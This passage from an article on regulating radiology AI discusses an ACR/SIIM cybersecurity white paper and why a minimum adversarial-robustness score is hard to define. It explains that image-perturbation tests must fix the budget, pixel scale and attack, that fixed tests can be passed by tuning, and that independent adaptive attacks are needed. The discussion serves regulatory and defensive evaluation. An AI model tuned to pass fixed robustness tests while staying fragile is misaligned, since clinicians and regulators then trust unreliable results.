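The College and SIIM had also endorsed a separate white paper on cybersecurity in August 2025. Chen and his co-authors intended it to replace a 2019 practice parameter, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* summarises its advice for practices that use AI and cloud storage as encryption, checks on suppliers and monitoring for "adversarial threats". In security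 writing, that phrase can mean any hostile activity, so the advice may not cover perturbed images.

A minimum score would be hard to write into any of these texts. The regulator would have to specify the perturbation budget, the pixel scale, the attack and whether the test alters the original file or the resized copy. Without those details, a model could earn a high score by resisting changes too small to matter. The regulator would also need someone independent to design an adaptive attack for each product, since manufacturers could tune their models to pass a fixed test.
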